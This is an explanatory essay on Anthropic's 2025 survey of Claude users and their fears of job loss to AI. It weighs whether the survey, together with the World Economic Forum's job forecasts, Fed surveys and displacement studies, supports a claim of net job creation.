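# Reading Anthropic's Survey of 81,000 Claude Users as a Sign of Net Job Creation

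## The survey, the post and the argument in outline

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, interviewed 80,508 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. The conversations covered many topics, including health, learning and loneliness, and many of them touched on work. Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang examined what users said about work in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published on April 22. They found that one fifth of respondents had voiced concern about economic displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of most of its work, to AI.

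Commentators drew opposite lessons from the finding. Some took it as a warning from the people who know the tools best. Others considered the workers' fears alongside forecasts of new jobs and employers' staffing plans, and concluded that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. This optimistic reading is a claim about net job creation, which is the number of jobs created minus the number lost over the same period. Gross job creation counts only the new jobs. If an economy gains six million new jobs while seven million disappear, gross creation is six million and the net result is a loss of one million. Interviews about hopes and fears measure neither, so the optimistic reading depends at least as much on the forecasts and staffing plans as on the survey.

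### How Anthropic ran the interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Participants lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Anthropic published the first results on March 18, 2026, in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

Anthropic calls the tool Anthropic Interviewer and describes three stages in using it. First, researchers set a study's goals and questions, and Claude drafts an interview guide that they revise. Claude then interviews each participant live, in the participant's own language, and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, the software groups the answers into themes and pulls out quotations, and researchers check and interpret the results.

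Three of the set questions shaped most of the published findings. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against the vision or their values. None of these questions mentions employment, so anyone who talked about losing work did so unprompted or in reply to a follow-up.

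Anthropic inferred much of what it later reported rather than asking participants directly. Claude worked out people's occupations from passing remarks and could identify the career stage of about half of the respondents. It also searched the transcripts for passages in which people described their own role as at risk. Respondents could voice more than one concern, and the average was 2.3. Anthropic warns that some of these inferences may be wrong and that its respondents were personal account holders who chose to take part.

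### Who worried, and about what

Anthropic has published several counts of worried respondents, each using a different definition of worry. The broadest includes the 22.3% who raised concerns about jobs and the economy, a category that included inequality and stagnant wages as well as unemployment. Only unreliability, such as invented facts and citations, came up more often, at 26.7%. Concern about jobs and the economy also predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did.

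The March report also has a separate count for economic displacement, which 18% of respondents raised, 4% because they had experienced or observed it and 14% because they expected it. A larger group, 28%, mentioned economic gains from AI, with 19% having seen such gains and 9% hoping for them. Among these users, people who had seen gains outnumbered those who had seen displacement by nearly five to one. For an optimist, that is probably the most encouraging figure in the survey, though it counts people who said they had gained rather than jobs. The gains were also concentrated among people who work for themselves. Of entrepreneurs, small business owners and others working independently, including people with side projects, 47% reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. Freelance creative workers were the most evenly split, with 23% describing benefits they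 had experienced and 17% describing precarity.

Perceived job threat, the central measure in the April analysis, is narrower than any of these. Anthropic counted respondents only if they said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or probably would soon. A developer who worried that companies would stop hiring juniors would be in the worried fifth but might not be counted as perceiving a threat. Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to perceive a threat. Ninzaverse, a newsletter that covered the report, estimated from Anthropic's chart that roughly 8% of the early-career group did, compared with 4% of the senior group. If those estimates are about right, well under half of the worried fifth feared for their own jobs in the near term.

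### Observed exposure

Anthropic wanted to know whether people in the occupations where AI was doing the most work were worried. It used a measure called observed exposure, which is how much of an occupation's task list people hand to Claude at work. A task is a single piece of a job, such as drafting a contract clause.

Anthropic introduced the measure in a March 2026 paper on the labor market and built it from three sources. O*NET, a US database, lists the tasks that make up around 800 occupations. A 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scores tasks on whether a large language model, such as Claude, could at least double the speed of the work. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The third source is Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for.

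A task counts as covered when a language model could in theory speed it up and when Claude's traffic shows enough work-related use of it. Full automation of a task earns full weight. Use that assists a person earns half. Anthropic then averages over the occupation's tasks according to the time that workers spend on each, so that in simplified form:

observed exposure = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × weight)

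Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that Claude's customers have fully automated, 30% on tasks where Claude assists, and 30% on tasks that rarely appear in Claude's traffic. The score is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.55, or 55%. This is lower than the 70% of the clerk's time spent on tasks where Claude plays some part, because assisted tasks count at half weight.

Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers score 67%. At the other end, 30% of US workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders, have zero exposure because their tasks appear too rarely in the data to reach the minimum. Actual use is far below what the theoretical scores would allow. Language models could in principle speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33%.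 Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy as fully feasible, for instance, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for a person to check the output can all limit actual use.

Anthropic describes observed exposure as a measure of displacement risk, and employment projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics give that some support. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, an occupation's projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower, a relationship Anthropic itself calls slight. Eloundou's theoretical scores alone show no such relationship, so the usage data do appear to add relevant information. They also make the measure depend on how one company's customers use Claude, which is heavily for writing code.

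Anthropic found that perceived job threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Exposure is 75% for programmers and zero for cooks, so the fitted line predicts that the share who see their own job under threat will be about 10 percentage points higher among programmers (7.5 × 1.3 = 9.75). Respondents in the top quarter by exposure mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

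Those two figures describe the same pattern, but the threefold ratio sounds more dramatic because it starts from a low base. A rise of ten points from that base, across nearly the full range of the scale, means that most people even in highly exposed occupations did not describe their own role as threatened. The March report had found worry about displacement to be fairly even across job categories, probably because it counted worry about displacement of any kind, including other people's, whereas the April analysis isolated the fear for one's own position. A cook and a programmer may be equally uneasy about what AI will do to workers in general, but only the programmer has much reason to fear for their own job.

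### Productivity, scope and speed

Most respondents who discussed their productivity said that AI had raised it. Claude rated each account on a seven-point scale, with 1 for less productive, 2 for no change, and 3 to 7 for gains of increasing size. The mean was 5.1. Claude gave a 5 to a statement about finishing four hours' work in half the time, and a 7 to one about building a website in four or five days when it used to take months. About 3% reported no gain or a loss, and 42% gave no clear indication. Because five of the seven points stand for improvement, a mean of 5.1 is further above "no change" than it would be on a scale with its neutral point in the middle.

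Respondents at the top and bottom of the pay range reported the largest gains. They included well-paid software developers and a low-paid customer service representative who used AI to adapt one reply into another. But several of the low-paid respondents had gained outside their paid work. One delivery driver was using Claude to start an online business, and a landscaper was building a music application. Management, the occupational group with the highest ratings, consisted mostly of entrepreneurs. Scientists and lawyers reported the smallest gains, and some lawyers complained that the model strayed from precise instructions.

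In about a quarter of the interviews, respondents said who kept the benefit. Most of them named themselves, citing faster tasks, a wider range of work or freed-up time. One in ten of those who named a beneficiary said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. Career stage made a difference here too, with 80% of senior professionals saying they personally benefited, compared with 60% of early-career workers.

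The most common improvement was in scope, meaning that users could do work they could not do before. Of the users who explicitly mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described gains in scope. One self-described non-technical person, for example, now builds whole software applications. In the same group, 40% described doing the same work faster. An accountant, for instance, built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes.

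A gain in either scope or speed could add work to the economy or remove it. Another respondent said that hiring a social media manager would be over budget, and used AI instead. If that person would never have hired anyone, AI has added output without taking anyone's job. If they would otherwise have hired a cheaper freelancer, the freelancer has lost a contract. The accountant's gain was in speed, and the hour and three quarters the tool frees each time could go to other clients or could mean that the firm needs fewer accountants.

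Claude also rated how AI had changed the speed of each person's work, this time from 1 for much slower to 7 for much faster, with 4 for no change. Anthropic plotted these ratings against perceived job threat and found a U-shaped relationship. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel threatened, including some artists and writers who found the tools too rigid for their own work but still expected AI to make work in their fields harder to find. Among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the speedup. Anthropic's explanation is that a role's future becomes less certain when the time needed for its tasks is shrinking quickly.

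### Two readings of the same answers

Rod Martin published one of the hopeful responses in late April 2026. His post set the survey's findings beside surveys of chief executives' headcount plans and a World Economic Forum forecast of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created. He argued that AI replaces tasks rather than people, and that it makes human accountability more valuable. Accountability means having to answer for a result and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

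A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts participants in the debate over AI and labor into three camps. The "excited", including the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, believe that AI will create more opportunities for human labor than it eliminates. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer. The "alarmed", including the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, foresee a large and rapid effect that leaves workers worse off. The optimistic reading of Anthropic's survey matches the excited camp's view, although Amodei is among the most prominent members of the alarmed camp.

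Other commentators found the U-shaped curve worrying. In *AI & the Economy*, Pieter Werner saw a paradox in the survey: the workers gaining the most from AI were also the most anxious about losing their jobs to it. The newsletter Ninzaverse called this anxiety the most rational thing in the data, because a worker who has become five times faster has to wonder whether the other four people who shared the work are still needed, while one whom AI barely helps can conclude that it is not yet good enough to take the job. It added that the usual advice to learn the tools offers little protection if the people who have learned them best are the most exposed.

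That arithmetic holds only if the amount of work stays fixed. If one person can do the work of five, four positions disappear when customers want no more than before, but none disappear when they want five times as much. One developer complained that project managers had started handing out harder tickets, and the newsletter also took this as evidence that the gain had gone to the company. But across the survey, most respondents who named a beneficiary named themselves.

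The claim that the heaviest users are the most afraid also goes beyond Anthropic's survey, which sampled only users and measured how much faster AI had made them, not how much they used it. In a later Anthropic survey of Americans, The Decoder reported, 54% of people who used AI daily at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic suggested that hands-on experience reduces the fear by showing where the tools fall short. People who are at ease with AI may also take it up more readily. The two results are compatible, since users may worry less than non-users while, among users, those with the greatest speedups worry more than those with modest ones. The link between large speedups and worry still makes it hard to attribute the fear to ignorance of the technology.

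A subtler version of the warning concerns how people enter a profession. In *The AI workplace paradox* (2026), a trade-press article on the survey, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out that the most exposed tasks tend to be the ones beginners learn on: documentation, basic coding and routine analysis. Automating them may leave the senior job intact but remove what Gogia called "the path into the job". Companies might notice only years later, when they run short of people with mid-level experience. This would fit the greater worry among early-career respondents, and it would be slow to show up in a count of existing jobs. Thomas Randall, research director at Info-Tech Research Group, drew a more hopeful lesson in the same article. Workers who feel that AI widens what they can do seem to feel better about it than those who feel that it speeds up their existing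 job, and he advised companies to design their use of AI accordingly.

### The optimistic reading in five premises

The numbered list below splits the case for net job creation into parts, which makes it easier to test. The list is a reconstruction and does not follow the wording of Martin's post.

1. Workers' fears of displacement overstate the danger.
2. Forecasts show a net gain, with more jobs created than lost.
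3. Chief executives plan to keep or add staff.
4. AI takes over tasks, not whole jobs.
5. Human accountability gains value as AI does more of the work.

Conclusion: the survey, taken together with forecasts and employers' plans, points to more jobs created than lost.

The premise that workers' fears are exaggerated only answers an objection. If it were true, fewer jobs would disappear than respondents feared, but it wouldn't follow that any new ones would be created. The argument still needs this premise because the survey on its own tends to count against net job creation. Perceived threat was highest where Claude does the most work and, leaving aside cases where it slowed work down, where it saves the most time.

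Of the argument's premises, only the forecast estimates both jobs created and jobs lost, so only it can supply a net figure. It predicts 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million. The chief executives' answers are evidence of headcount intention, which is what an employer says it plans to do with staff numbers rather than what it later does. They concern the near future and existing companies.

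The remaining two premises offer a mechanism that gives a reason to expect the hopeful outcome even without a forecast. Lisa Cohen, who teaches organizational behavior at McGill University, gave an academic version of the first part in McGill's *AI replaces tasks, not entire jobs* (2026). Cohen argued that AI destroys tasks but will rarely be able to do everything in a job, so people will have to decide what to do with the tasks and jobs that remain. That last step leaves the number of jobs more open than the slogan suggests, because an employer with four half-automated jobs may keep four people and ask more of each, or may combine the remaining work into two jobs.

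Which of these happens depends partly on how much more customers buy when AI makes a service cheaper to produce and its price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. A 10% price cut raises sales by roughly 5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by roughly 20% if it is 2. In the second case, the employer has a reason to keep all four people busy.

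Many people do not separate tasks from jobs as the optimistic reading requires. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's own staff. Over half of the staff expected that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they do now, but only one in twenty US workers expected this of their own job. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong. Both groups evidently reason from tasks to jobs in much the same way. They could be mistaken, but anyone defending the optimistic reading has to show why.

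The proposed reason is accountability. If someone must still answer for a contract, a diagnosis or a set of accounts, then a person is still needed however much of the drafting a machine does, and that person's judgment becomes worth more as machine output grows. This argument concerns the value of a role. A conclusion about the number of jobs also depends on how many people such roles will employ, since one person may be able to answer for work that previously occupied several.

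## Whether fear of losing a job foretells job losses

The optimistic reading starts from the premise that workers who fear AI exaggerate the danger. They could be exaggerating, and the number of jobs could still fall. Imagine an economy of 1,000 workers, 200 of whom expect to lose their job to AI within two years. Those two years might turn out in any of these ways:

| Workers who expect to lose their job | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
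|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 200 | 200 | 250 | +50 |
| 200 | 200 | 150 | −50 |

If 200 of 1,000 workers fear losing their jobs and 60 jobs disappear, more than three times as many workers were worried as jobs were lost. Employment could still rise by 30 or fall by 20, depending on whether employers create 90 new jobs or 40. Even if 200 jobs disappear, as the workers feared, employment could move either way. The worried workers can't report on new jobs at employers they have never heard of.

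### Limits of the April survey

The April analysis covers only volunteers with personal accounts, so it leaves out people who don't use Claude and people who use it only through an employer's account. Anthropic suspects this makes the results too positive, because active users who agree to an interview may have gained more than most and may be more likely to see the gains as their own. People with their own account also tend to choose what they use it for. The effect on fear of job loss is harder to guess, because someone who lost work to AI might have stopped using the tools or might have opened an account to look for something new.

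The one fifth who voiced concern about displacement were not asked about it directly, and surveys from the same period that included a direct question produced very different numbers. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans conducted in November and December 2025. Given a list of 20 possible harms from AI, 64% said they were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss on a five-point scale.

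Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang asked more narrowly about people's own jobs in the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 US household heads. In December 2025, just over 10% of workers agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI, up from 5% a year earlier. But 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. These answers are compatible because if one worker in ten loses a job, nearly everyone in the industry sees layoffs, even though most keep their own jobs.

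Within a two-month period, the share of people worried about AI and jobs was 10%, 20%, 60% or 64%, depending on the question and who answered it. Anyone who calls workers' fears exaggerated should specify which of these fears they mean.

Another difficulty is that Claude inferred a person's occupation and their fears from the same transcript. A programmer who says that AI will soon write all their code reveals both, while a contented programmer who spends the interview on a health problem may reveal neither. The respondents with a known occupation may therefore include too many anxious people. If Claude also assigned some people to the wrong occupation at random, those errors would make the link between observed exposure and perceived job threat look weaker than it is.

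The interviews also predate the AI models of 2026. By the middle of that year, Anthropic was describing a shift from short conversations to long tasks that Claude could do by itself, sometimes for hours. Users who felt safe in December 2025 were judging earlier tools, so their lack of worry is weak evidence about the risk they face now.

### What users gained and what they could not see

The gains in scope, the new businesses and the benefits that users said they kept are a better basis for optimism about jobs than the users' fears. If one person with an AI tool can do work that used to take a programmer, a designer and a bookkeeper, some businesses become cheap enough to start, and the successful ones may hire. Workers who keep the gains also have more to spend. When Anthropic asked Claude users directly in 2026, 82% reported gains in scope and 86% gains in speed, so the evidence for these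 benefits didn't come only from what people chose to mention in an open interview.

However, the delivery driver who is building an online shop adds nothing to employment until the shop earns enough to support him or pay someone else. Many such ventures are probably sidelines, since Claude conversations about starting a business peak on weekends. Some of the gains also come at other people's expense. In the same 2026 survey, 27% of users said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

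Respondents also cannot see the hires that an employer did not make. Suppose AI makes everyone on a ten-person team faster, and two of them leave for other jobs. The manager decides that eight people can now do the work and never advertises the vacancies. All eight could tell an interviewer that they had gained from AI, and nobody would report a loss, although the team has shrunk by a fifth. A layoff at least leaves someone who can report it, such as the technical support specialist who told Anthropic about losing a job to an AI system. Respondents can miss new jobs too. The eight would not know that a new company across town, which AI had made possible, was hiring.

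### A test against vacancies and layoffs

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' fears with labor-market records. The four researchers, from the University of Texas, the University of Michigan, the World Bank and RAND, surveyed 25,146 US respondents in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that they would lose their job because of generative AI within two years.

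The average answer was 20%. People who used AI at work put the chance at 25% on average, and non-users put it at 18%, but answers varied widely. The risk was below 5% according to 53% of non-users and 40% of users, while 10% of users thought it was above 50%. The estimate for non-users comes from a single wave, because the researchers asked only users until March 2026.

An average of 20% is high compared with ordinary job insecurity. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, US workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the following year at 13%. A 20% risk over two years is equivalent to a steady risk of about 10.6% a year (0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 0.8). If the two surveys are comparable, workers see the risk from AI alone as nearly as large as the risk they saw from all causes combined in 2024.

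Workers who used AI more at work were more afraid of losing their jobs. Each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the perceived chance of job loss, even among workers of similar age, education, race and gender in the same broad occupational group. Ten hours is a large difference, since the median user spent five hours a week with the tools. Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Among users with below-median fear, 48.5% used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of those with above-median fear. The more fearful group was more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and technology design (18.9% against 12.9%).

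To find out whether jobs were disappearing, the researchers compared occupations before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. This method is known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model for each occupation in each month is:

outcome = occupation's usual level + effect of the month + β × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + error

The outcome is either the logarithm of the number of job postings or the share of workers leaving employment. The occupation's usual level accounts for permanent differences, such as higher turnover in restaurants than in schools, and the effect of the month accounts for booms and slumps that affect everyone. "After ChatGPT" is 1 from December 2022 onward and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after ChatGPT became available. It captures the effect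 of AI only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Hartley and colleagues measured exposure with Eloundou's theoretical scores and converted them into predicted AI adoption. They did not use actual adoption because a struggling company may push its staff to use AI while it cuts jobs for other reasons, which would make AI look responsible for the cuts.

The estimated effects were not statistically significant. A 10-point increase in an occupation's predicted adoption went with a 2.7% relative fall in job postings, with a standard error of 2.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. The monthly rate at which employed people became unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. The effect on people leaving the labor force was even smaller.

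Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears have not come true and that they can rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. But their margin of error allows for a fall in postings of up to about 8% for each 10 points of predicted adoption, and for a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly rate of moving into unemployment. That rate is usually around 1.1%, so such a rise would mean a third more workers losing their jobs each month. The main estimates all lean toward fewer postings and more people leaving work, though none is distinguishable from zero.

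The results differed in one check, where the researchers replaced the theoretical scores with Anthropic's observed exposure. Postings fell by about 11% for each 10 points of predicted adoption, a result significant at the 1% level, while moves into unemployment still showed no significant change. The researchers are reluctant to make much of the fall in postings because AI use may be highest where employers were already cutting costs, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. That worry is reasonable, but theoretical scores also give weight to tasks for which hardly anyone uses AI yet, and this could hide a real effect where people do use it. Observed exposure is also the measure that tracked fear in the April survey, so the exception deserves more attention than a routine robustness check.

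Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who cites the study as proof that workers are wrong. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. A worker who answered in March 2026 was predicting what would happen by March 2028. Even the earliest answers, from 2025, came less than a year before the unemployment data end. The study therefore shows that exposed occupations had not seen large losses by late 2025, but it cannot show that the predictions failed.

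### Fear ahead of the losses

The researchers attribute the gap to workers learning what AI can replace by using it. Someone who has AI polish a memo sees a helpful assistant, while someone who watches it write working software sees it do a central part of their job. These beliefs can form well before any layoffs, because workers discover what the tool can do before their employer has reorganized around it.

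If this account is correct, fear among the people with the most hands-on experience of AI would be an early warning of job losses. However, using AI teaches workers about tasks but little about customer demand or their employer's plans. A programmer may see correctly that AI can write most of the code but wrongly conclude that the company will need fewer programmers. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether workers are correctly forecasting losses or misreading their own experience.

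Learning may also have little to do with the link between AI use and worry. People whose work is easier to automate may use AI for more hours and have more reason to worry, and anxious workers may use it more to keep up. Comparing people within broad occupational groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since "computer and mathematical occupations" covers very different jobs.

Workers are generally fairly good at predicting job loss. Stephens (2004), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that people's estimates of their risk of losing a job helped to predict who later lost one, even after he accounted for demographic traits linked to displacement. The average estimate can still be wrong. German and Australian employees' estimates were strongly correlated with later job losses but were, on average, twice as high as the actual rate. Workers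 in the United States have recently underestimated the risk, if anything. They gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their jobs in 2024, while the measured rate of job loss over a year was 16%.

These forecasts covered job loss from any cause, and people have far more experience of recessions and failing companies than of AI. Still, the forecasts give no general reason to discount American workers' fears. The evidence through 2025 supports the claim that most of the feared losses had not yet happened, which is narrower than the optimistic premise.

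### Later surveys of users and the public

In its April caveats, Anthropic called for structured surveys that asked about these topics directly, and it launched one that month, the Economic Index Survey. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions from mid-May to early June 2026, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% were in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women.

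One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within 12 months. When asked why, 38% of this group mentioned AI, so roughly 4% of all respondents both expected to lose their job and gave AI as a reason. Respondents were much more pessimistic about junior colleagues, with over a third putting the chance that one would lose their job within the year above 60%. Early-career workers were also the most concerned about job loss, as they had been in the April analysis, and this second survey didn't rely on Claude to detect passing remarks.

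The findings are harder to reconcile on heavy use. Anthropic measured how often each person handed Claude a whole task with little further input. Those who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their work in the coming year, yet they were more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. In April, by contrast, the users with the largest speedups were the most likely to feel threatened, apart from those whom AI had slowed down.

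Part of the conflict may come from the difference between delegating work and doing it faster. A business owner who hands whole tasks to Claude can keep the time saved, while an employee who finishes in half the time may wonder what the employer will do with the rest. Enthusiasts may also delegate more because they already expect AI to be good for them. Anthropic's results barely changed when it accounted for how long people had been using Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm, but it could not rule this explanation out. Optimism about one's own career is also compatible with fewer jobs overall, since a senior engineer who delegates the work of two juniors to Claude may be right to expect a raise even if the juniors lose their jobs.

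The Boston Fed survey also conflicts with the April pattern. Bracha, Hagler and Tang found that fear was highest among workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive, with an estimated 21.2% worried about losing their job. The figure was 6.4% for those who strongly disagreed and 6.1% for those who strongly agreed. The low figure for those who strongly disagreed is easy to reconcile with the April survey, because most of them had barely handed any tasks to AI, whereas the slowed-down artists in Anthropic's interviews were using it and struggling. The low figure for those who strongly agreed does conflict with the April survey. Bracha, Hagler and Tang suggest that these workers feel secure because they have used AI to their employers' benefit. But they make up only 6% of the workers in that analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

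Anthropic's Public Record poll also seems to contradict Hartley and colleagues. In the poll, people who used AI daily at work were less worried than people who didn't use it at all, while in Hartley's survey users gave themselves a higher chance of losing their job than non-users did. The wording of the questions is probably the main reason for the difference. The poll asked people aged 16 and over about job loss as one of many harms, so a retired person who had never used AI could be worried about a grandchild's job. Hartley's survey asked respondents about losing their own job within two years.

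The April link between exposure and fear has held up better. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% for those in less exposed ones. In the Public Record poll, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less. The New York Fed's data on unemployment in general show a similar pattern. Quartz reported in June 2026 that fear of rising unemployment had become strongest among educated, higher-income Americans, although it was outpacing actual layoffs. In the Boston Fed survey, however, workers in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%) were more worried than those in business services (15%), which is not the order that exposure to language models would suggest.

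An October 2026 study by Sacher and colleagues compared what US adults and Anthropic's staff expected of AI, rather than how they currently used it. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the researchers surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees in August. The study found that 39% of adults and 91% of staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by then, and staff expected 75%.

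The shared link between expecting AI to do more of one's own work and expecting higher unemployment supports the April finding that people's worries follow what AI can do in their jobs. But the April analysis concerned threats to people's own roles, while unemployment is a forecast about everyone, so this is not a direct replication. Staff experience also fits the idea that people learn by using the tools. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. However, people who believe in AI's potential are more likely to join an AI company, so daily contact with the technology may not have produced their expectations.

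Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. According to the Korean summary, the median adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Neither figure shows whether employment would rise or fall, because output can grow quickly while employers need fewer people. Americans seem to expect this. In October 2026, the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed over 7,300 US adults. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they thought AI would expand the economy but not the number of jobs.

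## The forecast of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created

Americans who expect economic growth without new jobs disagree with large employers around the world. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* estimates that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million in the five years to 2030. The Forum based this estimate on a 2024 survey that asked companies how their workforces would change. The companies took account of population growth, climate policy, trade and the state of the economy as well as AI, and the Forum counts a job as "displaced" whichever of these causes the loss.

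### How the Forum arrived at the totals

From May to September 2024, the World Economic Forum and its partner organizations surveyed chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy. They aimed for companies with at least 500 employees and excluded small businesses and informal work. The final data came from 1,043 companies with a combined workforce of over 14.1 million, in 22 industries and 55 economies that produce 88% of the world's output.

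Each company chose up to five occupations that it expected to grow, up to five that it expected to shrink and up to five that it expected to stay the same size. It could also name up to five that were still small but strategically important and growing. The company then estimated what share of its workforce each group made up and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030. The Forum averaged the answers for each occupation, counting "stable" as zero growth, and applied the average to employees in that occupation worldwide. In simplified form:

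change in jobs = current world employment in the occupation × average expected growth

The employment figures came from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its figures by occupation leave out China, so the Forum assumed that China has the same mix of jobs as the rest of the world and raised the total from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion. The forecast covers 1.18 billion of them, because the survey produced too little data for a reliable estimate for the occupations of the other 1.58 billion.

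The 170 million created are 14.4% of those 1.18 billion jobs, the 92 million lost are 7.8%, and the net gain of 78 million is 6.6%. The Forum rounds these to 14%, 8% and 7%. The net gain averages about 1.3% a year over five years. If employment in the occupations outside the forecast did not change, the gain would be 2.8% of the 2.76 billion total.

The companies that answered the survey employ the equivalent of about 1.2% of the workers in the forecast, so the forecast depends heavily on how their answers are scaled up. Farmworkers are the clearest example. The Forum expects 35 million more of them by 2030, equal to 45% of the net gain. Because the occupation already employs over 200 million people, an average expected growth rate of about 17% is enough to produce that increase. But the rate comes from a survey aimed at large companies, and much of the world's farm work is done on small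 farms that the survey did not try to reach.

### AI's part in the forecast

The Forum also asked companies what would drive the growth or decline of each occupation. It then divided the expected changes among 21 trends, including these nine:

| Trend | Net change in jobs by 2030 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Broader digital access | +9.9 |
| Growing working-age populations | +9.1 |
| Adapting to climate change | +5.5 |
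| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | +3.8 |
| Cutting carbon emissions | +3.1 |
| AI and information processing | +1.8 |
| Restrictions on trade and investment | +1.3 |
| Slower economic growth | −1.6 |
| Robots and autonomous systems | −4.8 |

According to the World Economic Forum, companies expected AI and information processing to create about 11 million jobs and eliminate about 9 million. The net gain of 1.8 million is about 2% of the 78 million net jobs forecast overall, and the category also includes big data and virtual reality. If losses were a fifth higher than companies expected, the gain would disappear. Companies expected robots to cause the largest net job loss on the Forum's list, and combining robots with AI gives a net loss of 3 million.

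The 21 trends add up to a net gain of about 42 million jobs, so 36 million of the 78 million have no stated cause. This is partly because the Forum limited how many jobs it attributed to any one trend in any one occupation, to reduce the effect of random variation in the answers. The limit was 1.61 million for new jobs and 872,000 for lost ones. The Forum also ignored any link between a trend and an occupation that fewer than three companies had mentioned. The 35 million extra farmworker jobs probably account for much of the gap. The limit on losses could also hide some of AI's effect in very large occupations such as cashiers, where companies named AI among the main reasons for decline.

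Even with that uncertainty, the forecast gives little support to the idea that AI itself will create the new jobs. An optimist can still use it to argue that employment will grow while companies adopt AI, because people will need food, houses and nursing care. That claim is weaker, and it would be wrong if AI eliminated many more jobs than companies expected in 2024.

### The 2027 edition

The companies surveyed for the forecast of 78 million net new jobs responded in mid-2024, nearly two years before Martin cited it. On December 3, 2026, the Forum published new figures in *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which draws on more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers. These employers expected AI to both create and eliminate more jobs than any other trend. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported the approximate gains and losses behind the new net figure in *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业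 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026).

| Millions of jobs | 2025 edition, to 2030 | 2027 edition, to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Created, all trends | 170 | 217 |
| Lost, all trends | 92 | 128 |
| Net, all trends | +78 | +89 |
| Created by AI | 11 | 19 |
| Lost to AI | 9 | 18 |
| Net from AI | +1.8 | +0.4 |

Expected job losses to AI doubled between the two editions. Some of the increase comes from wider coverage. The Forum puts the net gain of 89 million at 6% of current employment, which implies a base of roughly 1.5 billion jobs. Losses to AI still rose from about 0.8% to 1.2% of the jobs covered.

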